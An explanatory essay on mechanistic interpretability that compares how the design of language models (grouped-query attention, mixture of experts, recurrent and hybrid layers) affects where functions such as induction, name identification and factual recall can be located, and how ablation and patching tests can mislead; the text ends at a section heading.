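# How a language model's architecture affects where its functions are located

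## The parts of a language model and what it means to locate a function

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could follow. Nobody programs the steps in between. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions, and the resulting computation has no labels showing what each part does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies how this computation works. Its researchers want to know, for example, which part of the network supplies the capital of France, or which part copies a name from earlier in the prompt.

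Most of the field's best-known findings come from the dense transformers of GPT-2's time. Newer models keep the overall design but change some of the parts, so it is unclear whether a function found in one place in the older design will be in a similar place in a newer one. That question is hard to state without knowing what the parts do and what "place" means.

### The base design

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts out as a learned code for the token. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in:

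new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream carries results from earlier layers to later ones but does no computing itself. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it out. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream's vector into logits. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

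The additions matter a great deal for interpretability. Since the final vector is a sum, a researcher can split it into the contribution of each component and see how much of the score for "Paris" came from where. (The split is approximate, because a normalisation step comes just before the logits.)

Attention heads move information between positions. At every position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If Aₜₛ is the weight that position t gives to position s, and vₛ is the value at s, then position t receives

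Σₛ Aₜₛ vₛ

which the head multiplies by an output matrix and adds to the stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs simply add, even though engineers write the whole layer as one big matrix operation. That is what makes it reasonable to study one head at a time. They also separated two jobs inside a head. Queries and keys settle where information comes from, while values and the output matrix settle what gets copied.

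The feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each position's vector separately. It expands the vector into a list of numbers typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original size. The entries of the long list are called neurons. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding these layers than attention, and mostly studied toy models without them.

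Few language models now use a design in which every attention head has its own queries, keys and values (multi-head attention, MHA) and every token passes through the same feed-forward layer. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counted attention designs across 138 model cards in a public gallery of architectures in early December 2026. Classic MHA was the main mechanism on four cards, including GPT-2 XL's. Grouped-query attention or a close relative appeared on 96, and 32 had some kind of recurrent layer. The trend is clear, although counting cards gives more weight to developers with many releases.

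### Sharing keys and values

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token has to look back at the keys and values of everything before it. Serving software keeps these in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, and has to load the whole cache at every step. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, identified this loading as a severe bottleneck and proposed grouped-query attention (GQA) to relieve it. Several query heads share one set of keys and values, which together make up a KV head. Numbering heads from zero, query head i computes

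headᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ Kⱼᵀ / √d) Vⱼ, with j = ⌊i/r⌋ and r = query heads ÷ KV heads

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, d is the length of a key, and ⌊i/r⌋ means i/r rounded down.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Each layer has 12 query heads and 2 KV heads, so r = 6. Query heads 0 to 5 use KV head 0, and heads 6 to 11 use KV head 1. For example, head 7 uses KV head ⌊7/6⌋ = 1. The heads in a group share the keys they search and the values they copy from, but each has its own query, so they can attend to different tokens. Each also has its own output matrix. Switching off the values of KV head 0 removes the values that six query heads copy from, which cannot happen in MHA.

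Raschka gives the size of one layer's cache, at two bytes per number, as 2 × sequence length × KV heads × head dimension × 2 bytes. The size doesn't depend on the number of query heads, so Qwen2.5-1.5B needs a sixth of the cache it would need with MHA. GQA seems to reduce quality only slightly. Ainslie and colleagues converted T5-XXL, an older Google model, from MHA to GQA with eight KV heads, using 5% of the original training computation. Time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, and the average score over seven tasks fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Using a single KV head reduced the time further, to 0.24 seconds, but lowered the score to 46.6.

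Llama 4, Gemma 4 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use grouped-query attention (GQA). DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 use the main alternative, multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed vector per token instead of full keys and values.

### Routing tokens to experts

A mixture of experts (MoE) changes the feed-forward layer and leaves attention alone. In place of one feed-forward layer it has N smaller ones, the experts, plus a router that gives each expert a score for the token at hand. Only the k experts with the highest scores run. With gᵢ for the weight of expert i and Eᵢ(x) for its output on the vector x, the layer produces

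y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ = 0 for every expert outside the top k

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), the router sets all scores outside the top k to minus infinity and then applies softmax. Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2. The last two experts get zero weight, the first two get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x). The router may send the next token to a different pair of experts.

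Designers use many experts because they add capacity without a matching increase in computation. Shazeer and colleagues compared models that all ran four experts per token, with roughly the same amount of computation, and varied how many experts the router could choose from. The largest, with 4,096 experts, reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 24% below that of the model with four. Current models use a small fraction of their parameters on each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion and DeepSeek V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion, according to the table Raschka maintains in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*.

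Shazeer and colleagues noticed that routers tend to keep sending tokens to the same few experts, because an expert that gets more tokens learns faster and then attracts still more. They added a training penalty that pushes the experts towards equal use. Some of the division of functions among experts in such a model may therefore reflect this penalty as much as anything about the text.

### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size state

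GQA makes the cache smaller, but the cache still grows with every token. A recurrent layer removes the growth by folding the whole past into a state of fixed size. The family includes state-space models such as *Mamba* (2023), whose cost scales linearly with the length of the text, and linear attention. In a simple gated form, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, use to describe Mamba's successor Mamba-2, the state S is a matrix and each token changes it as follows:

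Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The layer multiplies the old state by a token-dependent factor αₜ between 0 and 1, then adds a matrix that pairs the new value vₜ with its key kₜ. It reads from the state by multiplying it by a query. Queries, keys and values do the same jobs as in attention, but the layer sums the key-value pairs into one matrix instead of storing them separately.

Suppose keys have two entries, and ignore the shrinking. If v₁ is stored under the key (1, 0) and v₂ under (0, 1), the keys are at right angles, so a query of (1, 0) returns exactly v₁. A third token then adds v₃ under the key (0.6, 0.8). No third direction is at right angles to the first two, so the same query now returns v₁ + 0.6 v₃. Softmax attention would have kept the three pairs separate and could put nearly all its weight on v₁. In general, a state can hold only as many cleanly separable pairs as its keys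 have entries, and Yang and colleagues call collisions inevitable beyond that.

Their own design, Gated DeltaNet, handles the collisions better. Before writing, it erases what the state currently returns for the new key:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and βₜ sets how strongly to overwrite. With αₜ = βₜ = 1 in the example, the key (0.6, 0.8) now returns exactly v₃. But the query (1, 0) returns 0.64 v₁ − 0.48 v₂ + 0.6 v₃. The newest item is clean and the older ones have paid for it.

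The size of a model's state also limits how much it can copy, whatever its update rule. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model that must repeat a random string of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of D fails more than half the time if its state has fewer than L log₂ D − 1 bits. There are more possible strings than states, so different strings must lead to the same state, and from one state the model can give only one answer. The paper notes that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

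Real states are much bigger than that. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models, the recurrent states total 147.8 MiB, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026). That is over a billion bits, and a 100,000-token prompt needs only about two million, so a shortage of bits probably isn't what limits these models. Collisions are a more likely limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates the effective capacity of Qwen3.5's state at about 128 associations per head. Jelassi and colleagues add that a model with enough room may still not learn to use it.

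Developers mostly respond with hybrid models, which keep ordinary softmax attention in some layers and make the rest recurrent. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen models have 16 GQA layers and 48 Gated DeltaNet layers. Their cache grows by 65,536 bytes per token, reaching about 6.6 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. With GQA in all 64 layers, it would be four times as large. Kimi K3 has the same three-to-one ratio of recurrent to attention layers, but it combines MLA with a layer type related to Gated DeltaNet. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba-2 with GQA.

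Many of these models combine several design changes. The largest Qwen3.5 model is a hybrid, shares keys and values in its attention layers, and routes tokens to experts. It differs from GPT-2 by these three design changes and by seven years of changes in data and training.

### Two test tasks

To locate a function, researchers need a behaviour that is simple enough to score and that nearly every model shows, and two such behaviours have become standard.

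Induction is the continuation of a repeated sequence. If the text contains A B and later A again, the model should predict B. The tokens can be random, so the model can't rely on knowledge of the world. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, two heads in different layers perform induction. The early head copies information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of B records that A came before it. When A appears again, the later head, called the induction head, attends to that position and copies B. The later head depends on information the early head has written to the residual stream, so induction heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers. The pair is a minimal example of a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour.

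In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model must complete a sentence with the name of the indirect object. Given "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", it should continue with "Anna". The usual score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the task through GPT-2 small and described a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Name-mover heads copy a name to the end of the sentence. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the subject (S), Tom, whose name occurs twice. Backup name movers contribute little until a researcher switches off the main ones, and then they take over much of the copying.

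GPT-2 small is only moderately good at the task. It got 79.7% of the prompts right in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

### What "function F sits in component C" can mean

The backup heads raise an awkward question. Does name copying sit in the name movers, if the model can largely manage without them? It depends on which of several claims one has in mind, and papers often use the same words for all of them. There are at least four:

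1. C is necessary. Without C, the model can no longer do F.
2. C is sufficient to steer the result. Changing C's activity alone is enough to change the outcome of F.
3. F is concentrated in C. C carries most of F, and few other components matter.
4. C is the only such place. Nothing else in the model does F or could take over.

Ablation tests whether C is necessary by switching it off and checking what the model can no longer do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to switch it off: setting its output to zero, replacing the output with its average, and replacing it with the output from another prompt. Setting the output to zero is the crudest method because it can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, and some of the damage may come from that input rather than from the loss of C.

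Activation patching tests whether C can change the result. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and on a corrupted one that does not, then copies C's activity from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the model then gives the right answer, C's activity was enough to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this direction denoising. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one is called noising, and is a kind of ablation because it shows what the model needs.

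To measure how concentrated a function is, Venkatesh ablates heads one at a time, starting with the most damaging, and counts how many it takes to destroy 80% of the performance. The fewer heads it takes, the more concentrated the function is. The count also depends on whether the unit is a KV head or a query head. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one KV head serves six query heads, so ablating it can have the same effect as ablating all six.

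No single experiment can establish that C is the only place where the function is located, because that claim covers every other component in the model, including ones that become active only when C fails.

In a toy example, a model has 100 heads, and two of them, A and B, can write "Anna" to the final position. The other 98 have nothing to do with names. The corrupted prompt contains no names, so neither A nor B has a name to copy. The table shows the model's answer for three ways of wiring A and B.

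| Wiring | Switch off A | Switch off B | Switch off both | Patch in A alone | Patch in B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either head is enough | right | right | wrong | restored | restored |
| Joint: both heads are needed | wrong | wrong | wrong | not restored | not restored |
| Backup: B writes only when A is silent | right | right | wrong | restored | not restored |

In the redundant pair, head A is not necessary, because B can perform the function without it, but A is sufficient, because patching it in restores the answer. The function is highly concentrated, in 2 heads out of 100, but A is not its only location. A researcher who relied on ablation would report that A does nothing, while one who relied on patching would report that A performs the function. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone can also give the wrong count, because A and B both score zero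 and so would not rank near the top.

In the joint case the results are the opposite, and each head is necessary but not sufficient. The backup case is the hardest of the three, because head B looks irrelevant in every test of a single head and its effect appears only after head A is removed.

The choice of corrupted prompt can also change whether a head is judged sufficient, even when the model's wiring stays the same. Suppose the corrupted prompt contains other names, so that its right answer is "Kate". If the researcher patches redundant head A into that run, A writes "Anna" while B still writes "Kate", so the two answers tie.

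Very large components pass some tests regardless of where a function is located. For example, patching the entire residual stream at the last layer always carries the answer over, and deleting the token codes at the input always destroys it. A claim about location is more informative the smaller the component is and the less the intervention affects unrelated abilities.

These problems arise in practice. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that removal and transplant gave different results in hybrid models because later layers compensate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends accepting a circuit only if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search. This standard is sensible, but a perfectly redundant circuit would fail the ablation step unless the researcher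 removed both copies together. Wang and colleagues aimed to cover this gap with their completeness criterion, which tests whether the proposed circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. They reported that their criteria supported the IOI circuit but also pointed to things it left unexplained.

### Reading what a component represents

Ablation and patching show how a component affects the output. Researchers use other tools to find out what information the component holds.

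A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a concept, such as whether the current token is a verb, from a component's activity. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) uses k-sparse probes, which are limited to k neurons. If a probe can predict the concept from one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, so a probe alone supports none of the four claims above.

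Probes often need many neurons, and the usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if the concepts' directions are nearly at right angles, although the concepts then interfere slightly with one another. As a result, individual neurons respond to several unrelated concepts and are called polysemantic. A neuron that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

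Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo the mixing. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Researchers normally have to train one for every layer they want to study, which takes a lot of computation. Using an SAE also changes the unit of location from the neuron to the feature, which is a direction in the activity and may involve many neurons. A concept that looks scattered across a layer's neurons can therefore look compact when researchers examine that layer's features instead.

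## Three views on what decides where a function sits

Researchers have looked for the same few functions in models of different designs, and they explain what they find in three ways. The task view is that any model must perform certain steps to predict text, so similar models emerge whatever their components. The architecture view is that a model's components determine where its functions sit. The measurement view is that the question has no single answer, because the result depends on which unit a researcher examines and which test they run. Few papers present only one of these views, and several provide evidence for two.

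### The task view

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, found that Mamba, which has neither attention nor feed-forward layers, recalls facts at much the same point in a sentence as a transformer does. They speculated that next-token prediction itself causes this, in any architecture. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads text from beginning to end, and each position can use only what came before it.
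2. The last token of a subject's name is therefore the first point at which the model can tell who or what the subject is.
3. Recognising the subject there is useful, because anything that follows may depend on it.
4. So a model of any design that reads in order will learn to recall facts about a subject at the end of its name.

In the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", the first token, "Michael", could also refer to Jackson or Phelps. The token "Jordan" identifies the subject, and the model can use what it knows about him at every later token.

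This argument is appealing because it starts from something all these models share, so it also covers designs that nobody has built yet. But it identifies only the earliest point at which recall is possible, which need not be the best one. At "Jordan", the model hasn't yet processed the words that show whether the question is about his sport or his birthplace. It could process the rest of the question first and then look up one fact. The argument therefore needs a further premise, perhaps that the last position has too few layers to identify the subject, interpret the question and retrieve the answer. It also gives no reason to expect recall to happen in any particular component.

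A broader version is the universality hypothesis, that different networks converge on similar algorithms for similar tasks. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested it by comparing Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same data. They trained SAEs on both and looked for the Mamba feature whose activity best matched each Pythia feature. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds, so changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. This is limited evidence for universality, though, because the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, and any decent language model has to keep track of which token it is reading.

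### The architecture view

Venkatesh argues that shared key-value heads are bottlenecks, which is one of two separate arguments for this view. In grouped-query attention (GQA), losing one key-value head disrupts every query head that shares it. Multi-head attention has no such shared part, so Venkatesh concludes that functions in GQA models depend on fewer components.

Venkatesh reports this pattern for name identification, induction and factual recall. The premises are true by construction, but the conclusion could be true only because of which components are counted. If a function is spread evenly over the 12 query heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, destroying 80% of it takes ten ablations when the researcher removes query heads but two when the researcher removes KV heads, even though the function is distributed the same way in both cases. To show that sharing changes what a model learns,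 researchers would have to count the same unit in both designs.

The other argument comes from hybrid models. Call it the cheapest-component argument:

1. Softmax attention can retrieve an exact earlier token more precisely than a fixed-size state can.
2. Training adjusts each component to reduce whatever prediction error remains.
3. Once attention supplies the right token, little error remains from which the recurrent layers could learn to supply it.
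4. So retrieval ends up in the attention layers, and the recurrent layers learn other things.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, give this kind of explanation, attributing the division of labour in hybrids to attention's greater expressivity. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, make the strongest claim, that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention, because removing attention reduced it to zero. That result shows that retrieval needs attention, but not that it needs nothing else. When Zeng and colleagues removed only the first recurrent layer from several hybrids, retrieval accuracy fell to 5% or less with all the attention layers intact. *The Key Handoff* (2026) also reports that a recurrent layer after the last attention layer retrieved from its own memory. A looser division of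 labour has better support. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, found that exact retrieval survived only through attention, while the recurrent state carried the output language and the persona.

The best evidence for the argument that a function settles in the component that can learn it most easily comes from an experiment by Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025). In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, they trained hybrids that alternate recurrent layers with sliding-window attention, which sees only a fixed number of recent tokens, and varied only the size of that window. Longer windows made long-range recall worse, contrary to what one would expect. On the simplest test of finding a planted fact in 131,000 tokens of text, models with short windows succeeded about 30% of the time, and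 the model with a 2,048-token window almost never did. With the long window, attention could handle most of what the training text required, so the recurrent layers never learned to remember over long distances.

The same paper also shows that architecture is only part of the explanation. Cabannes and colleagues trained another model with a window that switched at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens, and tested it at 2,048. It had the same architecture as the model that failed, but it matched the short-window models on long-range recall. The architecture makes one component the easiest to use, but the training conditions determine whether the others are under any pressure to learn.

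Later training can also make a hybrid model rely more on attention or more on its recurrent state. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 hybrid in the ordinary way. Accuracy rose from 20.2% to 25.0% when only attention could reach the earlier context, but stayed at about 5% when only the recurrent state could. Adding a training objective that cut off attention's access to the context made the model use its recurrent state more and also improved overall accuracy. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which transformers converted into hybrids learned to make almost no use of their new linear-attention part.

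The two arguments therefore support different kinds of claim. No training method can undo the wiring that makes six query heads depend on one KV head, but a different method can change the division of labour in a hybrid, because the model learns that division during training.

### The measurement view

The measurement view starts from what a researcher actually does:

1. A claim about location reports what happened when someone intervened on a chosen unit in a chosen way.
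2. Models contain redundancy, so several sets of units can pass the same test.
3. The units in one design often have no exact counterpart in another.
4. So a function has no location apart from a unit and a test, and an apparent difference between two architectures may be a difference between two measurements.

Premise 2 has the most evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. That work used small networks and toy tasks, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different, interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) argue that circuits aren't unique in Mamba-2 either, where two sets of heads that barely overlapped each had a large effect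 on the model's predictions. They conclude that finding a circuit doesn't show that it is the only one.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook because the same name can refer to different units. A "head" may be a query head or a KV head. In Mamba-1, every channel (one entry in the layer's internal vector) has its own gate, which controls how strongly a token writes to the state. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and the channels in each head share a gate. An expert is a whole feed-forward layer.

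The size of the units studied can change the conclusion, even within one model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were largely the same across examples of a task, but also across different tasks. The neuron circuits were specific to a task but varied between examples. In *Towards Universality*, the close match between Pythia and Mamba almost disappeared when the comparison used neurons instead of SAE features.

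The choice of test matters just as much. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with resampled ones gave completely opposite results for the same neurons. In Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues found that removing blocks of recurrent layers identified the first block as essential for retrieval. Copying a block's final-position output between prompts instead identified the block at layers 16 to 18, but removing that block left accuracy at 100%.

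Some answers are still better than others. If two circuits can each do the job, that is a fact about the model. If a researcher applies the same test to the same unit in two models and gets different results, the models differ. The amount of ambiguity also varies. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found alternatives less often when a model was confident of its answer. Jiang and Zhang didn't see the problem in Mamba-1 channels or in Pythia. They suspect that it arises when a model "gates more coarsely than it computes", as Mamba-2 does. If they are right, how ambiguous the measurements are depends partly on the architecture.

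### Same algorithm, same depth, same concentration

Much of the disagreement between the task view and the architecture view comes from running three claims together. When a paper reports "the same mechanism" in two models, it may mean any of these:

- Same algorithm: both models carry out the same steps.
- Same relative depth: the steps happen at the same fraction of the way through the layers.
- Same concentration: the function depends on equally few components.

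None of them implies the others. Two models could follow the same steps, one using a single head in its middle layers and the other using 50 heads near the end.

All three views can be checked against Bick and colleagues' study of how models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. A gather head condenses each answer option into the option's last token, and an aggregate head in a later layer picks out the correct option. The researchers pruned each model and counted the aggregate heads it needed to keep most of its score.

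| Model | Design | Steps | Layers | Aggregate heads | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | transformer | gather, then aggregate | 16 and 17 of 32 | 1 | 98% |
| Llamba-8B | Mamba-2 | gather, then aggregate | 16 and 17 of 32 | 2 | 95% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mamba-1 | gather, then aggregate | 35 and 36 of 64 | 4 | 86% |

The algorithm is the same and the depth is nearly the same, but the concentration differs. The shared steps support the task view and the different head counts in the table support the architecture view, so both views can be right. Llamba learned by imitating Llama, so only Falcon-Mamba gives independent evidence about depth. The four "heads" in Falcon-Mamba are single channels, which are much smaller units than Llama heads, so the two models' head counts are not directly comparable.

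The two views conflict mainly over depth. The task imposes an order, since a model must gather information before aggregating it, but those steps could happen in layers 3 and 4 or in layers 30 and 31. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared which texts different models treat as similar at each layer, and found that layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B resembled layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Those layers are about a third of the way through Llama and half of the way through Gemma, which fits the idea that models share an order of steps better than the idea that each step happens at the same fraction of the depth. Architecture can also restrict where a function sits. IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids in the study by Zeng and colleagues have four attention layers out of 40, so if attention does the lookup, it can happen only in those four layers.

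Findings conflict most sharply on factual recall. Sen Sharma and colleagues place it in the early to middle layers, while Venkatesh finds the critical head of the larger Qwen2.5 models in the first layer. But one result comes from patching and the other from ablation, so the measurement view can also explain the conflict.

### What each view predicts

| | Task view | Architecture view | Measurement view |
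|---|---|---|---|
| Shared keys and values | GQA and MHA models carry out the same steps in the same order | Functions depend on fewer components in GQA models | The gap shrinks when researchers count the same unit in both |
| Facts | Every design recalls them at the end of the subject's name | The component, and perhaps the layer, changes with the parts available | Patching, ablation and editing point to different places |
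| Retrieval | Recurrent models and transformers use the same steps | Attention does the lookup in hybrids, and purely recurrent models need more heads | Several sets of heads qualify, and removal and transplant disagree |
| Experts | Experts perform the same functions as an ordinary feed-forward layer | Routing divides functions among experts, so losing one expert removes particular abilities | Experts look specialised or general depending on whether the unit is the expert, the neuron or the route |

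Many of these predictions can be true at once, so it helps to ask what would count against each view. A model that reads in order but recalls facts somewhere other than the end of the subject's name would weaken the task view. The bottleneck argument would be much less interesting if functions were equally concentrated in GQA and MHA models with identical training, counting by query heads in both. The argument that a function settles in the component that can do the job most easily would be undermined if a hybrid, under ordinary training, learned to do exact lookup in its recurrent layers even though attention could reach the same tokens. The measurement view would matter much less if different units and tests consistently located a function in the same place.

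## Does sharing keys and values concentrate circuits in fewer heads?

In GQA, several query heads depend on one KV head. It is unclear whether this also causes training to put a function into fewer heads. Almost all the direct evidence comes from Venkatesh's comparison of two model families. A second paper seems to find the opposite only because it mislabels several of its models.

### Pythia against Qwen2.5

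Venkatesh compared three Pythia models (160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters), which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion), which use GQA. Each model did the IOI task, an induction task and a factual-recall task. The facts came from a set of 493 prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The chemical symbol for gold is", which covered ten fields and had one-token answers. For each task, Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until performance had fallen by 80%.

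The gap was large at around 1.5 billion parameters. Destroying recall of facts that the models shared took 50 ablations in Pythia-1.4B and one in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Destroying induction took 22 in Pythia and 6 in Qwen. The IOI task showed the same contrast. Its five most important heads were in five different layers in Pythia-1.4B, from layer 0 to layer 23, but all five were in layer 0, the first layer, in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They were also in layer 0 in the 7B Qwen model, but in the 0.5B model they were in layer 23, its last.

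Venkatesh describes a phase transition within the Qwen family, in which factual recall comes to depend on a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Three models are limited evidence for a sudden transition. But most current models share keys and values, so if sharing does concentrate circuits in fewer heads, large modern models might be easier to analyze than the small older ones that researchers usually study.

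### What one ablation removes

In Pythia, one ablation removes one query head. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it could remove one query head or a KV head that serves six.

Venkatesh attributes the concentration in Qwen to shared KV heads, because ablating one KV head "ablates an entire row of query heads simultaneously". The head numbers are consistent with this, since the five most damaging heads for the IOI task share a single KV head in each of three Qwen2.5 models. In the 1.5B model, they are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, and heads 6 to 11 share KV head 1. In the 7B model they are heads 1 to 5 of layer 0, and in the 0.5B model they are heads 0 to 4 of layer 23. In both of those models, heads 0 to 6 share a KV head.

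Separate tests of every query head would be unlikely to pick out five neighbours from a single group in all three models. The simplest explanation is that the procedure removed one KV head and recorded the same damage for every query head in its group, in which case the five top heads would be a single result listed five times. It is also possible that the heads in a group share the work, since they all copy from the same values.

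Venkatesh's software allows either kind of ablation. TransformerLens stores one set of values per KV head and later copies it to the query heads, according to the documentation for *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*. Setting an entry to zero before the copying removes a whole group, while setting a head's output to zero afterwards removes one query head.

The comparison depends heavily on whether we count query heads or key-value (KV) heads. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, for a total of 384. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, each with 12 query heads and 2 KV heads, for a total of 336 query heads and 56 KV heads.

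| | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B, if one ablation removes a query head | Qwen2.5-1.5B, if one ablation removes a KV head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 384 | 336 | 56 |
| Ablations to destroy induction | 22 (5.7%) | 6 (1.8%) | 6 (10.7%) |
| Query heads silenced | 22 | 6 | 36 |
| Ablations to destroy recall of shared facts | 50 (13.0%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (1.8%) |
| Query heads silenced | 50 | 1 | 6 |

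If the unit is the query head, induction is clearly more concentrated in Qwen. If the unit is the KV head, which seems more likely, six ablations silence 36 query heads, though perhaps only one head in each group contributes to induction. The number of query heads that matter would then be between about 6 and 36. Pythia's 22 falls inside that range, so the induction count can't show in which model induction is more concentrated.

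The result for facts is more robust, because even six query heads are far fewer than 50. But 50 may be too high, because heads that compensate for each other rank low when removed one at a time, so the procedure may remove many irrelevant heads before it reaches them. The choice of facts also matters in Pythia. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-1.4B on its own set of facts, the top head was in layer 12 and scored 0.90. On the easier shared facts, the top head was in layer 23 and scored only 0.55. The figure of 50 comes from the shared facts, where no single head in this model mattered as much. In Pythia-6.9B, the top head was also in a different layer, 16 instead of 4, but the top score rose from 0.66 to 0.83.

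One of Venkatesh's measurements counts the same unit in both model families, because query heads have their own attention patterns even when they share keys. It records how much attention each query head paid, on repeated random sequences, to the token that an induction head should copy. Qwen2.5-7B had noticeably fewer high-scoring heads than Pythia-6.9B, and they clustered in the middle layers, while Pythia's were scattered.

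This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the difference is real, but an attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, not whether the model's output depends on that head. Pythia-160M, which also uses MHA, had a single dominant induction head, so induction can be concentrated in one head without shared keys.

### A circuit or a broken input?

In the larger Qwen models, the single KV head whose ablation destroys factual recall is in layer 0, the first layer. Heads there receive only token embeddings. They can move information from earlier tokens to the current position, but no earlier layer has combined the words into a subject or identified which fact is needed.

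A single head in layer 0 is unlikely to carry out a whole task. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, for example, performs several steps across successive layers. A head in layer 0 could detect that a name is repeated, but it could not also perform the later steps. Every later layer receives layer 0's output, so removing a head from layer 0 may make the model fail the task by disrupting the input to the components that perform it.

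Early layers do this general kind of work in other models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early blocks write extreme values into the vectors of a few tokens. The residual stream carries these values through most of the network until late layers cancel them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the feed-forward parts of the fourth and fifth layers write the values. Heads throughout the model use the resulting near-constant vectors, whatever the text is about. It is unknown whether Qwen's critical KV head is related to this, but the finding shows how an early component could be necessary for nearly everything without storing any facts.

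The induction result is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, that losing one KV head in layer 0 breaks everything. If that were true, a single ablation should have destroyed induction, but it took six. The head may therefore matter much more for some tasks than for others. This argument assumes that Venkatesh ranked heads for induction by how much damage removing them caused. If the ranking used attention scores, the layer-0 head may never have been among those removed.

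A simple control would be to remove the same KV head and measure how well the model predicts ordinary text. If prediction collapses there too, the head is part of the model's general preparation of its input. If only factual recall gets worse, the claim that the head is a bottleneck for recall becomes much stronger. Patching could also test what information the head carries, which ablation can't. If copying the head's activity from a prompt about France into one about Italy changed the answer from Rome to Paris, the head would at least carry information about the subject.

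### Other differences between the two families

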